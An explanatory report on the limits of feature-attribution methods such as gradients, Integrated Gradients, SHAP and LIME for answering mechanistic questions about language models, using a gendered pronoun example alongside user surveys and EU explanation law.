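# Why explanation methods leave mechanistic questions about language models unanswered

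## What is being asked when someone asks why a model links a word to a concept?

Language models are computer programs that continue text. Given a series of words, a model assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude build their replies by repeatedly choosing what comes next according to those probabilities. Developers design the training procedure, but they do not write the rules the trained model uses to turn words into probabilities. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover those rules, or at least to explain particular outputs.

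Many models give "she" a higher probability than "he" after "The nurse said that", although the phrase doesn't mention gender. A user who notices this may ask why the model links nurses with women.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. When the prompt contained "nurse", GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. When "man" replaced "nurse", "he" rose to 31.5% and "she" fell to 2.4%. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. Ten models chose between "he", "she" and "they" for sixty occupations, with no hint of the person's gender, and most picked "she" for the nurse.

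Two models in that group belong to OLMo-2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The version with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) also picked "she" for the surgeon, the engineer and the firefighter. The one-billion version picked "he" for almost everyone, including the nurse. So when a model picks "she" after "nurse", that alone is weak evidence that the choice has anything to do with nursing.

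Any figure for the nurse sentence without a named source is an invented illustration.

### From "nurse" to "she"

GPT-2 reads the sentence as four tokens, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Each token gets a list of numbers, its hidden state, which at the start reflects little more than which token it is and where it stands. The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the smallest GPT-2 and 48 in the largest. In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, giving some of them more weight than others, and a small feed-forward network then reworks each hidden state separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as a sum, leaving out some rescaling:

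new hidden state = old hidden state + attention's addition + feed-forward network's addition

The model predicts the next word from the hidden state at the last token, "that". This token has no gender of its own, so any information from "nurse" has to reach it through attention, in one layer or over several. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, the separate units that move information between tokens, so there are many possible routes.

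At the end the model converts the last hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. Divide one probability by another and the total cancels, leaving

P(she) / P(he) = exp(score of "she" − score of "he")

For the GPT-2 figures, the left side is 22.4 / 3.1, or about 7.2, so the score for "she" was about 2.0 points higher than the score for "he". After "The man said that", it was about 2.6 points lower. Changing one word moved the gap by 4.6 points, and a full account of the model's workings would show which additions, in which layers, caused that change.

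### Five questions inside the "why"

Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, count any answer to a why-question as an explanation, and *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) treats "why?" as a request for causal information. But the "she" has several kinds of causes: the words of the prompt, the hidden states between the prompt and the output, and the texts the model was trained on. The user could be asking about any of them.

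| Question | Put to the nurse sentence | A sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Which input words mattered? | "Nurse" accounts for most of the lead of "she"; "said" for almost none. |
| Counterfactual | What would change if a word were different? | With "man" for "nurse", "he" becomes far likelier than "she". |
| Content | What does the model represent about "nurse"? | The hidden state at "nurse" has a component that also turns up at "actress" and "mother". |
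| Mechanism | By which internal steps does this change the output? | An attention head in a middle layer copies that component to "that", and a later layer converts it into a higher score for "she". |
| Origin | What in training produced the link? | The training texts had "she" near "nurse" far more often than "he". |

Most explanation tools address the question of influence through feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to one output. According to Barez and colleagues, these methods show which inputs matter, but not necessarily how the model processes them.

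A counterfactual answer must specify an alternative, and it depends on which one is chosen. Replacing "nurse" with "man" compares a stereotype with an explicit statement of gender, since "man" is male by definition, while replacing it with another occupation compares two stereotypes. In the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2, replacing "nurse" with "surgeon" leaves "she" as the top prediction, but replacing it with "plumber" changes the prediction to "he". Someone who tried only "surgeon" would conclude that the occupation made no difference.

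Questions about content concern features, which are directions or units inside the model that respond to a recognisable property such as "female". In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe how to test for such a feature, using the example of a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, and it reached its strongest values only when the bridge was present. They note that a sceptic could still call it a mere correlate until an experiment shows that it affects what the model writes. Similarly, a "female" feature might respond to the word "nurse" but have no effect on the model's choice of pronoun.

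A mechanistic question is about the internal parts and steps by which a model turns an input into an output. Researchers often answer it with a circuit, a subset of the model's parts and connections said to carry out the behaviour. The output alone rarely shows which steps produced it. For example, if an earlier sentence has already called the nurse "she", a later "she" could come from the stereotype, from the pronoun the text gave this nurse, or from repeating the last pronoun in the text. Trinley and colleagues built test sentences of this kind to distinguish the three, looked inside the models, and found that all three contributed, with their relative strength varying from model to model.

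Answering the origin question requires looking outside the running model, at its training. Ehsan and Riedl point out that the make-up of the training data can explain why a face-recognition system misclassifies women of colour more often than other people. Showing that training produces the nurse link is fairly easy. Vig and colleagues took sentences built from 17 templates and 169 professions, swapped each profession for a word of the opposite gender to its stereotype, and measured how much the odds between the two pronouns changed. On average, the odds rose by 112 times their starting value in the smallest standard GPT-2, but by 0.12 times in a copy with random, untrained weights.

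Identifying which training texts are responsible is harder. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed OLMo 3, whose makers publish its training data, through the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. They asked for stories about workers in fifteen occupations without stating a gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the raw model's after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. Yet the first-stage texts contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and their mentions of most of the occupations leaned male. The sample answer in the table, a count of "she" near "nurse", would not have explained this shift.

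Other writers use "why" differently. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) distinguishes questions about what a system does, why, how and where. His "why" questions concern the regularities in the world that the system's behaviour tracks, and his "how" questions cover much of what this report counts as mechanism. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the philosophy of science, that different types of explanation suit different goals.

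### Whether the model should favour "she"

None of the five answers establishes whether the model's preference is justified. That depends on the standard used, and researchers use more than one. For Vig and colleagues, a perfectly unbiased model would give "he" and "she" equal probability after "The nurse said that". Gadhia and colleagues compare a model's assumptions with the share of women in each occupation in the 2025 US labour statistics, and find that OLMo 3 overestimates that share in all but the most heavily male jobs. No model can meet both standards for an occupation in which most workers are women, because probabilities that match the workforce would not be equal. Neither standard indicates whether the particular nurse in the sentence is a man or a woman.

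A model can also produce a correct output by an unreliable method. If the text has already used "she" for the nurse, then "she" is the right continuation, but a model that relied on a stereotype to predict it will be wrong when the text uses "he" for a nurse.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces after training. Readers tend to judge such an account by whether it makes sense to them, but it can make sense and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

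"The model wrote 'she' because it associates nursing with women" is a highly plausible explanation, but it is at best partial for the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2, which also uses "she" for surgeons and engineers. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when it has legal consequences. People are more likely to question an explanation that is obviously bad.

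Nobody has a direct test of faithfulness because there is no complete description of a model's reasoning to compare an explanation with, even for an open model, where anyone can read every number. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the existing checks as proxies that rest on different assumptions, so their results can vary with the task and the model.

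### Correlation and intervention

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a three-step ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to sort evidence about the inside of a model by strength. The nurse sentence fits their scheme well.

Suppose a researcher finds that a model's hidden states at "nurse" resemble those at words for women. This correlation shows that the hidden states contain information about gender, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, the researcher can intervene by deliberately changing an input or a hidden state and observing the output. If removing the female component makes "he" more likely across many sentences, then changing that component affects the pronoun, at least under the conditions of the test. The pronoun may also depend on other routes through the model, some of which may matter more.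 The strongest kind of claim is that a given internal change would have produced "he" in one particular sentence.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude 3 Sonnet was asked to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and". The model offered five endings, three with "she" and two with "he". The researchers then forced an internal feature, which they had labelled as awareness of gender bias, to five times its normal maximum. The model now replied that such a sentence typically takes "she" or "her", gave two examples, and discussed gender stereotypes about professions. The experiment shows that the feature can change what the model writes about nurses, but not whether it contributed to the original five endings, because the researchers pushed it far beyond any value it takes in ordinary use.

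Researchers disagree about which counterfactual claims about language models they can verify. Vig and colleagues regard neural networks as an unusually easy case because anyone can run the same sentence through a model twice, whereas no doctor can see how the same patient would have fared on a different drug. Joshi and colleagues hold that most counterfactual claims about a model's internals remain unverifiable without carefully controlled data. Part of the disagreement is about what gets changed. A second run shows what happens when someone swaps "nurse" for "man" or overwrites particular numbers in a hidden state, but it doesn't show whether those numbers represent only gender. Anyone who says that the model wrote "she" because it represented the nurse as a woman is also assuming that they do.

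## What do users and auditors ask, and which tools are used to answer them?

In the studies that recorded people's questions, few asked an AI system about its internal steps. The tools built to answer users are of little help to those who do ask.

### The questions designers hear

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM for *Questioning the AI* about what users of their AI products wanted explained. They brought a list of questions that existing explanation methods could answer, and used the interviews to find questions it lacked. Three of the list's nine categories covered a system's training data, output and performance. The other six covered how the system works overall, why it gave a particular result, why it did not give a different one, what would happen if the input changed, which change would produce a different result, and which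 changes would leave the result the same.

"Why" and "why not" often ranked at the top and came up for every product, typically after a surprising result. Liao and colleagues recommend several methods for answering "why", including feature attribution, so a user who asks it will often get an answer about influence. The questions about changed inputs are counterfactual. Questions about training data are partly about origin, but they concern the data's source and amount, not which texts contributed to a particular output. No category covers what the model represents internally.

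Only "how" questions come close to being about the mechanism. Liao and colleagues match them with overall feature weights, and with decision trees or if-then rules that approximate the model. A decision tree, which is a flow chart of simple tests, can reproduce a neural network's answers without sharing any of its steps. Most users didn't seem to want more than this. Many of their "how" questions were only about the top features, or about whether the system took a certain feature into account. Only a few, from people with a background in AI, were about technical details. One designer could not imagine a busy doctor stopping to read more about the AI.

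The interviews produced 170 user questions, 46 of which fitted none of the categories. The researchers set aside 22 that made sense only for a particular product and sorted the other 24 into five new types. One type is a follow-up question about why the system uses a given feature at all. Someone who has just learned that the word "nurse" led a model to produce "she" might well ask the same question, and another set of scores would not answer it.

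Some designers had already encountered the limits of attribution. One who worked on text systems said highlighting the keywords behind a prediction could not explain why the system had made an error. Another had tried LIME, a popular attribution method, on a tool that predicted clothing sales. LIME identified the boot cut as the reason a pair of trousers would not sell, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

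All of this is second-hand, because the designers were reporting what users had asked them. The designers also worked for one company, mostly on tools for analysis and decision support, and were interviewed before chatbots were in wide use.

### The questions the public types

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) collected questions directly from users in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In their experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had help from "Theta", a fictitious language model whose responses the researchers had prepared in advance. After each response, participants could write a follow-up question, but they never saw a reply.

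The researchers sorted a random sample of 200 of these follow-ups. Most (61%) asked for more about the topic, 35 (17.5%) asked for sources, and 7 (3.5%) asked how the model had arrived at its answer.

These are percentages of the sampled questions, not of the participants. Averaged over the whole experiment, people wrote a follow-up after about 39% of the responses. If the sample is typical, only about 1.4% of responses led anyone to ask how the model reached its answer. With only seven such cases, sampling error alone would allow a true share of roughly 2% to 7% of follow-ups. Some of the seven may also not have been mechanistic questions in the strict sense. Kim and colleagues give the example "How did you make this determination?", and a person who asks that about the population of Brazil may be satisfied with a link to a census.

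People may still care how models work, but a trivia question gives them little reason to wonder about it. The user in the nurse example, by contrast, has noticed something odd. Participants in the experiment wrote follow-ups more often when they disagreed with Theta (57% of the time) than when they agreed (33%), which fits what the IBM designers said about surprising results.

Some people may also believe they already know how a model reached its answer. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses included a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers, often because a response cited a source or showed its working step by step. Three others firmly rejected the idea.

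An explanation can also stop people from asking questions even when it isn't right. When Theta gave a correct answer with neither explanation nor sources, participants wrote a follow-up 71% of the time, and adding an explanation cut this to 28%. For incorrect answers, the explanation had nearly the same effect, cutting follow-ups from 65% to 28%. So the 3.5% figure is reasonable evidence that mechanistic questions are rare when people look up facts, but it is much weaker evidence about people who suspect a bias and isn't evidence about auditors.

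### What a conversational explanation system does with "why"

Some researchers have built systems that take questions about a model in ordinary language. One such system, *InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023), explains three text models, including a hate-speech detector. A language model parses the user's question into a short command. The system then runs the corresponding operation and puts the result into a sentence template. If a user asks which tokens matter most in an abusive tweet, the system runs an attribution method and lists the tokens with the highest scores, such as insults. The templates keep the system from inventing results, but they limit it to questions for which it has an operation.

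*CoXQL* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) has a longer list of 31 operations and pairs 1,179 example questions with the correct commands. Most of the operations handle data, filters and help pages. The table shows what the list offers for the five questions about the nurse sentence.

| Question | Operation in CoXQL | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Influence: which words mattered? | Feature attribution | A score for each token |
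| Counterfactual: what would turn "she" into "he"? | Counterfactual | An edited sentence |
| Content: what does the model represent about "nurse"? | None | – |
| Mechanism: by which internal steps does "nurse" favour "she"? | None | – |
| Origin: which training texts produced the link? | Influential training examples | A list of texts, though no conversational system offered this when the dataset appeared |

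When asked where an output came from, InterroLang looks for training examples that resemble the input in meaning, because tracing actual influence takes too much computation. Those examples may have had no effect on the output.

CoXQL labels a plain "why" question, such as "Why do you predict instance 2451?", as a request for feature attribution with the default settings. The best parser, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, produced exactly the right command for 93.8% of the test questions. Because of how the question is labelled, even a perfect parser would turn this "why" into a request for attribution scores.

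No command matches a question about internal steps, so the parser may choose the nearest operation. The user then receives scores and may not notice that they answer a different question. If InterroLang's parser finds several operations about equally likely, the system asks the user which one they meant, but none of the choices will fit. For input it cannot handle, it gives a stock reply chosen at random. Wang and colleagues propose adding an operation that sends questions about related concepts to a language model, which answers them as it would any general question. The user might then get a good account of how language models work, but it would not be based on any measurement of the model they asked about.

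Wang and colleagues deliberately left out analyses of circuits and attention heads, which they consider poorly suited to conversation because these analyses depend more on pictures than on text. Feldhus and colleagues, by contrast, list component analysis among the most promising additions to their system.

Ten students tried InterroLang and rated its answers. They found the written rationales helpful in 62.5% of their ratings, compared with 42% for attribution scores. However, a separate language model wrote those rationales from the text and the predicted label, without access to the classifier's internals. Attribution did better in a second test, in which six people, four of them authors of the paper, tried to guess a classifier's output from its explanations. They were right 91% of the time when they had seen token scores, so these scores can evidently help someone predict a model's output.

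### What practitioners use

People who explain models professionally also rely mainly on attribution. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 doctors who also did research and 12 policy researchers, all of whom had used post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP. They typically looked at the five to eight features that contributed most to a prediction, and 21 of the 26 also checked whether certain features raised or lowered the prediction.

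In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used explanation methods. Twenty-four (70.6%) had used feature attribution, naming 16 different techniques between them. Four (11.8%) had used mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

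Ease of use influenced these choices more than evidence did. Eighteen respondents (52.9%) picked a method because it was easy to implement or had good documentation, 16 picked one because it was popular, and ten mentioned rigorous research and testing. Respondents could give several reasons, so these groups overlap.

Fifteen respondents (44.1%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The same number had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which tests whether an explanation is plausible but not whether it is faithful. Five had not evaluated correctness but assumed the explanations were right because they matched their expectations. Even so, 26 of the 34 respondents said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly.

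The survey had 34 participants, most of them in academia, so it can give only a rough picture. It also covers machine learning in general, not just language models. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

The same team had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. Mechanistic interpretability was a main topic in 19% of them and feature attribution in 18%, whereas in the survey attribution was six times as common. Convenience may explain part of the gap, since attribution tools come ready to install. Respondents may also not have needed an account of the mechanism for their purposes, which were chiefly finding patterns in data, building trust and fixing models.

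### What European law requires

Only three of the 34 respondents gave compliance with regulations as a goal, but European law requires several kinds of explanation, both for the people an AI system affects and for the authorities that check it. None of these requirements would help a chatbot user who wonders about a pronoun, because the individual rights apply to decisions about a person. Those rights could apply if a hospital used a language model to rank applicants for a nursing post and rejected a man whom the model ranked low.

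The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats recruitment systems of this kind as high-risk. The company that supplies one must prepare technical documentation, which the authorities can inspect. Annex IV, as adopted, requires this documentation to describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices, what the system optimises for and the relevance of its parameters. The documentation must also cover the origin and selection of the training data, tests for potentially discriminatory effects, and measures that help the system's users interpret its output.

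The annex doesn't explicitly require anyone to find out how a language model gets from "nurse" to "she", although "general logic" sounds like a request for the mechanism. Nobody wrote that rule, so a supplier can describe the architecture and training procedure accurately without knowing how it works. The annex's data requirements cover the origin of the training data as a whole, not which texts are behind a particular association. Tests for discrimination lead to counterfactual questions, such as whether the man's rank would change if his application carried a woman's name.

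The rejected applicant could turn to Article 86, which applies when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects someone and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It gives them the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used the system, here the hospital. The hospital must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The system's role depends largely on what the hospital did, such as whether a recruiter read the application or simply followed the ranking. The main elements of the decision raise the question of influence, which the hospital could answer by mentioning the applicant's qualifications and experience, without referring to any internal feature of the model.

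The documentation duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation dated 8 July 2026, postponed it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for recruitment and the other sensitive uses listed in the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under safety legislation. The law firm Cooley, in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, says the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. It is less clear when Article 86 starts to matter. The article is among the Act's remedies, outside the chapter on high-risk systems, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. But it covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems, so its practical effect before December 2027 is doubtful.

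If the hospital's software rejected the man without any human involvement, he could already request an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The case concerned a customer who wanted to know why a mobile phone company had refused her a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check.

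The Court ruled that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. That is a counterfactual answer, and the reference to her data also raises the question of influence.

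On this reading, a complete account of the mechanism could fail as an explanation to the person affected if she could not follow it. Yet the word "actually" seems to require a faithful explanation, and a company that cannot check its attribution scores may struggle to show that it has given one. The Court left more room for technical detail in disputes over trade secrets. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A regulator or judge could therefore see a fuller account of the system than the applicant does, but that would not settle whether findings about circuits are reliable enough to serve as evidence.

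## What does a feature-attribution score measure?

A feature-attribution method takes one number that a model has produced and divides the credit for it among the input tokens. For the nurse sentence, the number might be the logit of "she", the score that token gets before softmax. An input token's attribution score is positive if the token raised the number and negative if it lowered it. The main methods define "raised" in different ways.

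### Gradients

The gradient is the slope of the output, or how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. Nobody can feed a model slightly less of the word "nurse". But software can compute the slope of the output with respect to each number in the word's embedding, the list of numbers with which a token enters the model. A common way to get one score per token, known as gradient × input, is to multiply each number by its slope and add up the results:

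score of a token = sum over its embedding of (number × slope)

The calculation is cheap, because one backward pass through the network yields all the slopes.

A score based on the slope of the output can miss an input that matters, because the output can be flat where the slope is measured. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function with one input, x, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x does and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the input gets a score of zero, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. The same could happen with the word "nurse" in a language model's input. Making the word slightly weaker might change nothing, while removing it might change the pronoun the model produces.

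### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and his co-authors, who worked at Google, proposed a method called Integrated Gradients, which measures the slope along a whole route instead of at one point. The route is a straight line to the real input from a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. For an input x and a baseline b, the score of the i-th number is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dα

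The integral is the average slope as α goes from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real input). Software approximates it by averaging the slope at a set of points, typically 20 to 300. In the flat example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the route from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the change in the input, 2, gives 1, the full change in the output.

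The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline, as long as the function has no sudden jumps. Because of this property, called completeness, the scores have the same unit as the output. If the logit of "she" is 4 points higher for the sentence than for the baseline, the scores of the four tokens add up to 4. The scores therefore describe a difference between two inputs, and their total depends on the baseline.

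For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all zeros, which is not the embedding of any word. They reason that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so zero is the extreme case of unimportance. They used this baseline on a network that sorts questions by the type of answer required. The network had sensibly learned to associate "how many" with numerical answers, but it also associated the name "Charles" with yes-or-no questions. Finding these associations was useful and didn't require any knowledge of the network's internal steps.

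### Shapley values

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper in game theory about how to divide what a group of players earns together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them as the basis for SHAP, with parts of the input as the players. Imagine adding the words of a sentence one at a time, in some order, and noting how much the output changes as each word arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

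φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of words, S is a set of words that does not include word i, and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. Four words have 24 orders and 16 possible sets. Twenty words have more than a million sets, so in practice software tests a sample.

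Lundberg and Lee adapted results from game theory to show that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once. The scores must account for the whole output, an absent word must score zero, and a word's score must not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other words.

LIME, an older method described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), also works by removing words. It deletes words at random many times and runs the model on each damaged text. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to texts that are closer to the original, and uses the weights as scores. Lundberg and Lee showed that this procedure yields Shapley values if the importance of each damaged text follows one particular formula. LIME's usual settings do not follow it, so its scores need not add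 up to the output.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model behaves in a complicated way even near the original text, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. Yet the method can expose serious faults. They applied it to a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. They found that the classifier relied partly on the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism.

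### A calculation with two words

Suppose the sentence is "The gentle nurse said that", and the output f is the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". Let a be 1 if "gentle" is present and 0 otherwise, and let b do the same for "nurse". In one imaginary model, f = a·b, so "she" leads by 1 only when both words are present. In another, f = ½a + ½b, so each word adds ½ regardless of whether the other is present. Both models give f = 1 when both words are present.

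There are only two orders in which to add the words, so the Shapley values are easy to work out.

| Order | f = a·b: "gentle" adds | f = a·b: "nurse" adds | f = ½a + ½b: "gentle" adds | f = ½a + ½b: "nurse" adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gentle", then "nurse" | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| "nurse", then "gentle" | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Average | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Integrated Gradients gives the same result. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal α. The slope of a·b with respect to a is b, which equals α on this line, and α averages ½ from 0 to 1. The other model's slope is ½ at every point on the line, so its average is also ½.

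Every score in the table's last row is correct, and each pair adds up to 1. But a user who sees "gentle: 0.5, nurse: 0.5" cannot tell whether "nurse" favours "she" by itself or has no effect without "gentle". Sundararajan and colleagues say in their conclusion that their method does not address the logic the network uses or interactions between inputs.

Cruder methods do distinguish these two models. Deleting either word lowers the output by a full point in the first model, a·b, and by half a point in the second. The gradients at (1, 1) match these scores. However, the scores for a·b add up to 2, although there is only one point to explain.

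Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. For a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input with the value 1 because it alone limits the output, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other, even though they introduced Integrated Gradients.

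### What it means for a word to be absent

Both methods compare a word with its absence, but there are several ways to represent a sentence without "nurse". The software could replace the word with a fixed substitute, average the results over many substitutes, or average over real texts that contain the remaining words. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every one of them depends on assumptions of this kind.

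How a method defines an absent word can determine whether a word gets any credit. Lundberg and Lee define it by averaging over inputs that share the words still present. Suppose a model's output depends only on whether "nurse" is present, and every text in a set contains either both "nurse" and "hospital" or neither. Knowing that "hospital" is present then tells you as much about the output as knowing that "nurse" is, so the two words share the credit equally, even though "hospital" has no effect on the output. If the software instead swaps words in and out independently, "hospital" gets no credit. Lundberg and Lee's practical versions often assume that the inputs are independent, which avoids this problem but produces texts that nobody would write.

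A fixed substitute also introduces a comparison the user may not have intended. The seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 picks "she" for surgeons but not for plumbers, so "nurse" could get a much smaller score when the baseline is "surgeon" than when it is "plumber".

With so many options, it isn't surprising that methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A rank correlation is 1 when two lists put items in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.) They add that an impossibility theorem about attribution methods makes some disagreement unavoidable.

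Attribution scores also depend on how finely the text is divided. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets people group words before computing Shapley-style scores. In its example, GPT-4o mini had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare to a customer who won't eat raw meat. Scores for whole sentences picked out the two relevant ones, but couldn't show whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the only dish. When a user separated that phrase from the rest of its sentence, it received a high score. In a small test, four experts preferred groupings made by people to those of two automatic methods in 64% of comparisons, though this preference doesn't show that the resulting explanations are more faithful.

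### When the output becomes an input

Researchers developed these methods mainly for classifiers, which read a text and return one label. A language model also reads what it has already written. Suppose it continues the nurse sentence with "she had left her keys at home". After the model writes "she", that word becomes part of the input it uses to write "her". A user who asks why the model wrote "her" could therefore get either "she" or "nurse" as the answer.

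Nguyen (2026), of the company Guide Labs, argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until someone has made five choices. Nguyen calls these choices, which make up the attribution setting, a contract.

| Choice | Options for the nurse sentence |
|---|---|
| Quantity to explain | The logit of a token, its probability, or the logarithm of its probability |
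| What stays fixed | Nothing, or the words the model has already written |
| Output | One token, such as "her", or the whole continuation |
| Generation process | One token after another, or, in a diffusion model, a whole text that the model refines in steps |
| Eligible inputs | The prompt alone, or the prompt and the model's own words |

Nguyen's main example is a request to translate "The dog is black" into French, which the model translates as "Le chien est noir". Integrated Gradients gives different attributions for "noir" depending on which tokens can receive credit, and neither attribution is wrong. If every earlier token can receive credit, most of it goes to "Le chien est", since those words make an adjective likely to come next. If the software holds those three words fixed and divides the credit among the prompt tokens only, most of it goes to "black".

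Someone who sees that the model's own words received most of the credit for the next token may conclude that the prompt hardly mattered. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. For example, a developer investigating an invented fact in a summary might find high scores on the preceding words of the summary and low scores on the source document. The developer might then blame the model's habits of phrasing, even though a passage in the source caused the error.

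Holding the model's words fixed doesn't fully solve the problem. With "she had left" in place, the scores for "her" measure only what "nurse" adds once "she" is already there, which may be very little, even though "nurse" may be the reason the model generated "she". Nguyen notes that such scores add up to the prompt's contribution given the earlier words, not to everything that influenced the token. Explaining the probability of the whole continuation captures more, because it includes the step at which the model generated "she". Boyle and colleagues go further by having the model generate new text. For each altered prompt, their tool collects ten responses and counts how many contain a given answer, so a word's score also includes its indirect effects through other words in the response.

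*DeltaTrace* (October 2026), for example, specifies the setting in which its scores are computed. The software stores a response and keeps it fixed, then masks chosen prompt tokens and measures how much less probable a chosen part of the response becomes. It divides that drop in probability into signed contributions that add up to the total, so a user can tell that each score is a share of the drop.

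### How much the setting changes the scores

Nguyen measured the effect of these choices on OLMoE, an open model. The model answered 120 factual questions in up to 16 tokens each, and Nguyen used Integrated Gradients to explain the logit of every token it wrote. When any earlier token could receive attribution, the model's own words received 29% of the total absolute attribution. The question received 25% and the system prompt, a standing instruction, received 10%. The other 36% went to the chat template, the markers that show where each turn begins and ends.

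Nguyen then held the model's words fixed and made only the prompt tokens eligible for attribution. This shifted the 29% to the other tokens and also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.63, and on average little more than half of the top five tokens stayed the same.

Changing the quantity had an effect of similar size. The prompt rankings for the logit and for the logarithm of the probability had a correlation of 0.57, although both describe the same token. They differ because softmax makes the probability of "she" depend on every competing token, while the logit of "she" depends on "she" alone. A word that raises the logit of "she" by one point and that of "he" by three can make "she" less probable, so it would have a positive score for the logit and could have a negative score for the log probability.

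These figures come from one attribution method and short answers to factual questions. Some of the reordering that Nguyen reports may also be numerical error rather than an effect of the setting. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the router switches between sub-networks, and each switch can make the output jump, so completeness fails. In a test on 60 of the questions, the typical gap between the sum of the scores and the true change in the logit was 56% of that change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Freezing the router's choices reduced the gap at 200 steps to 17%.

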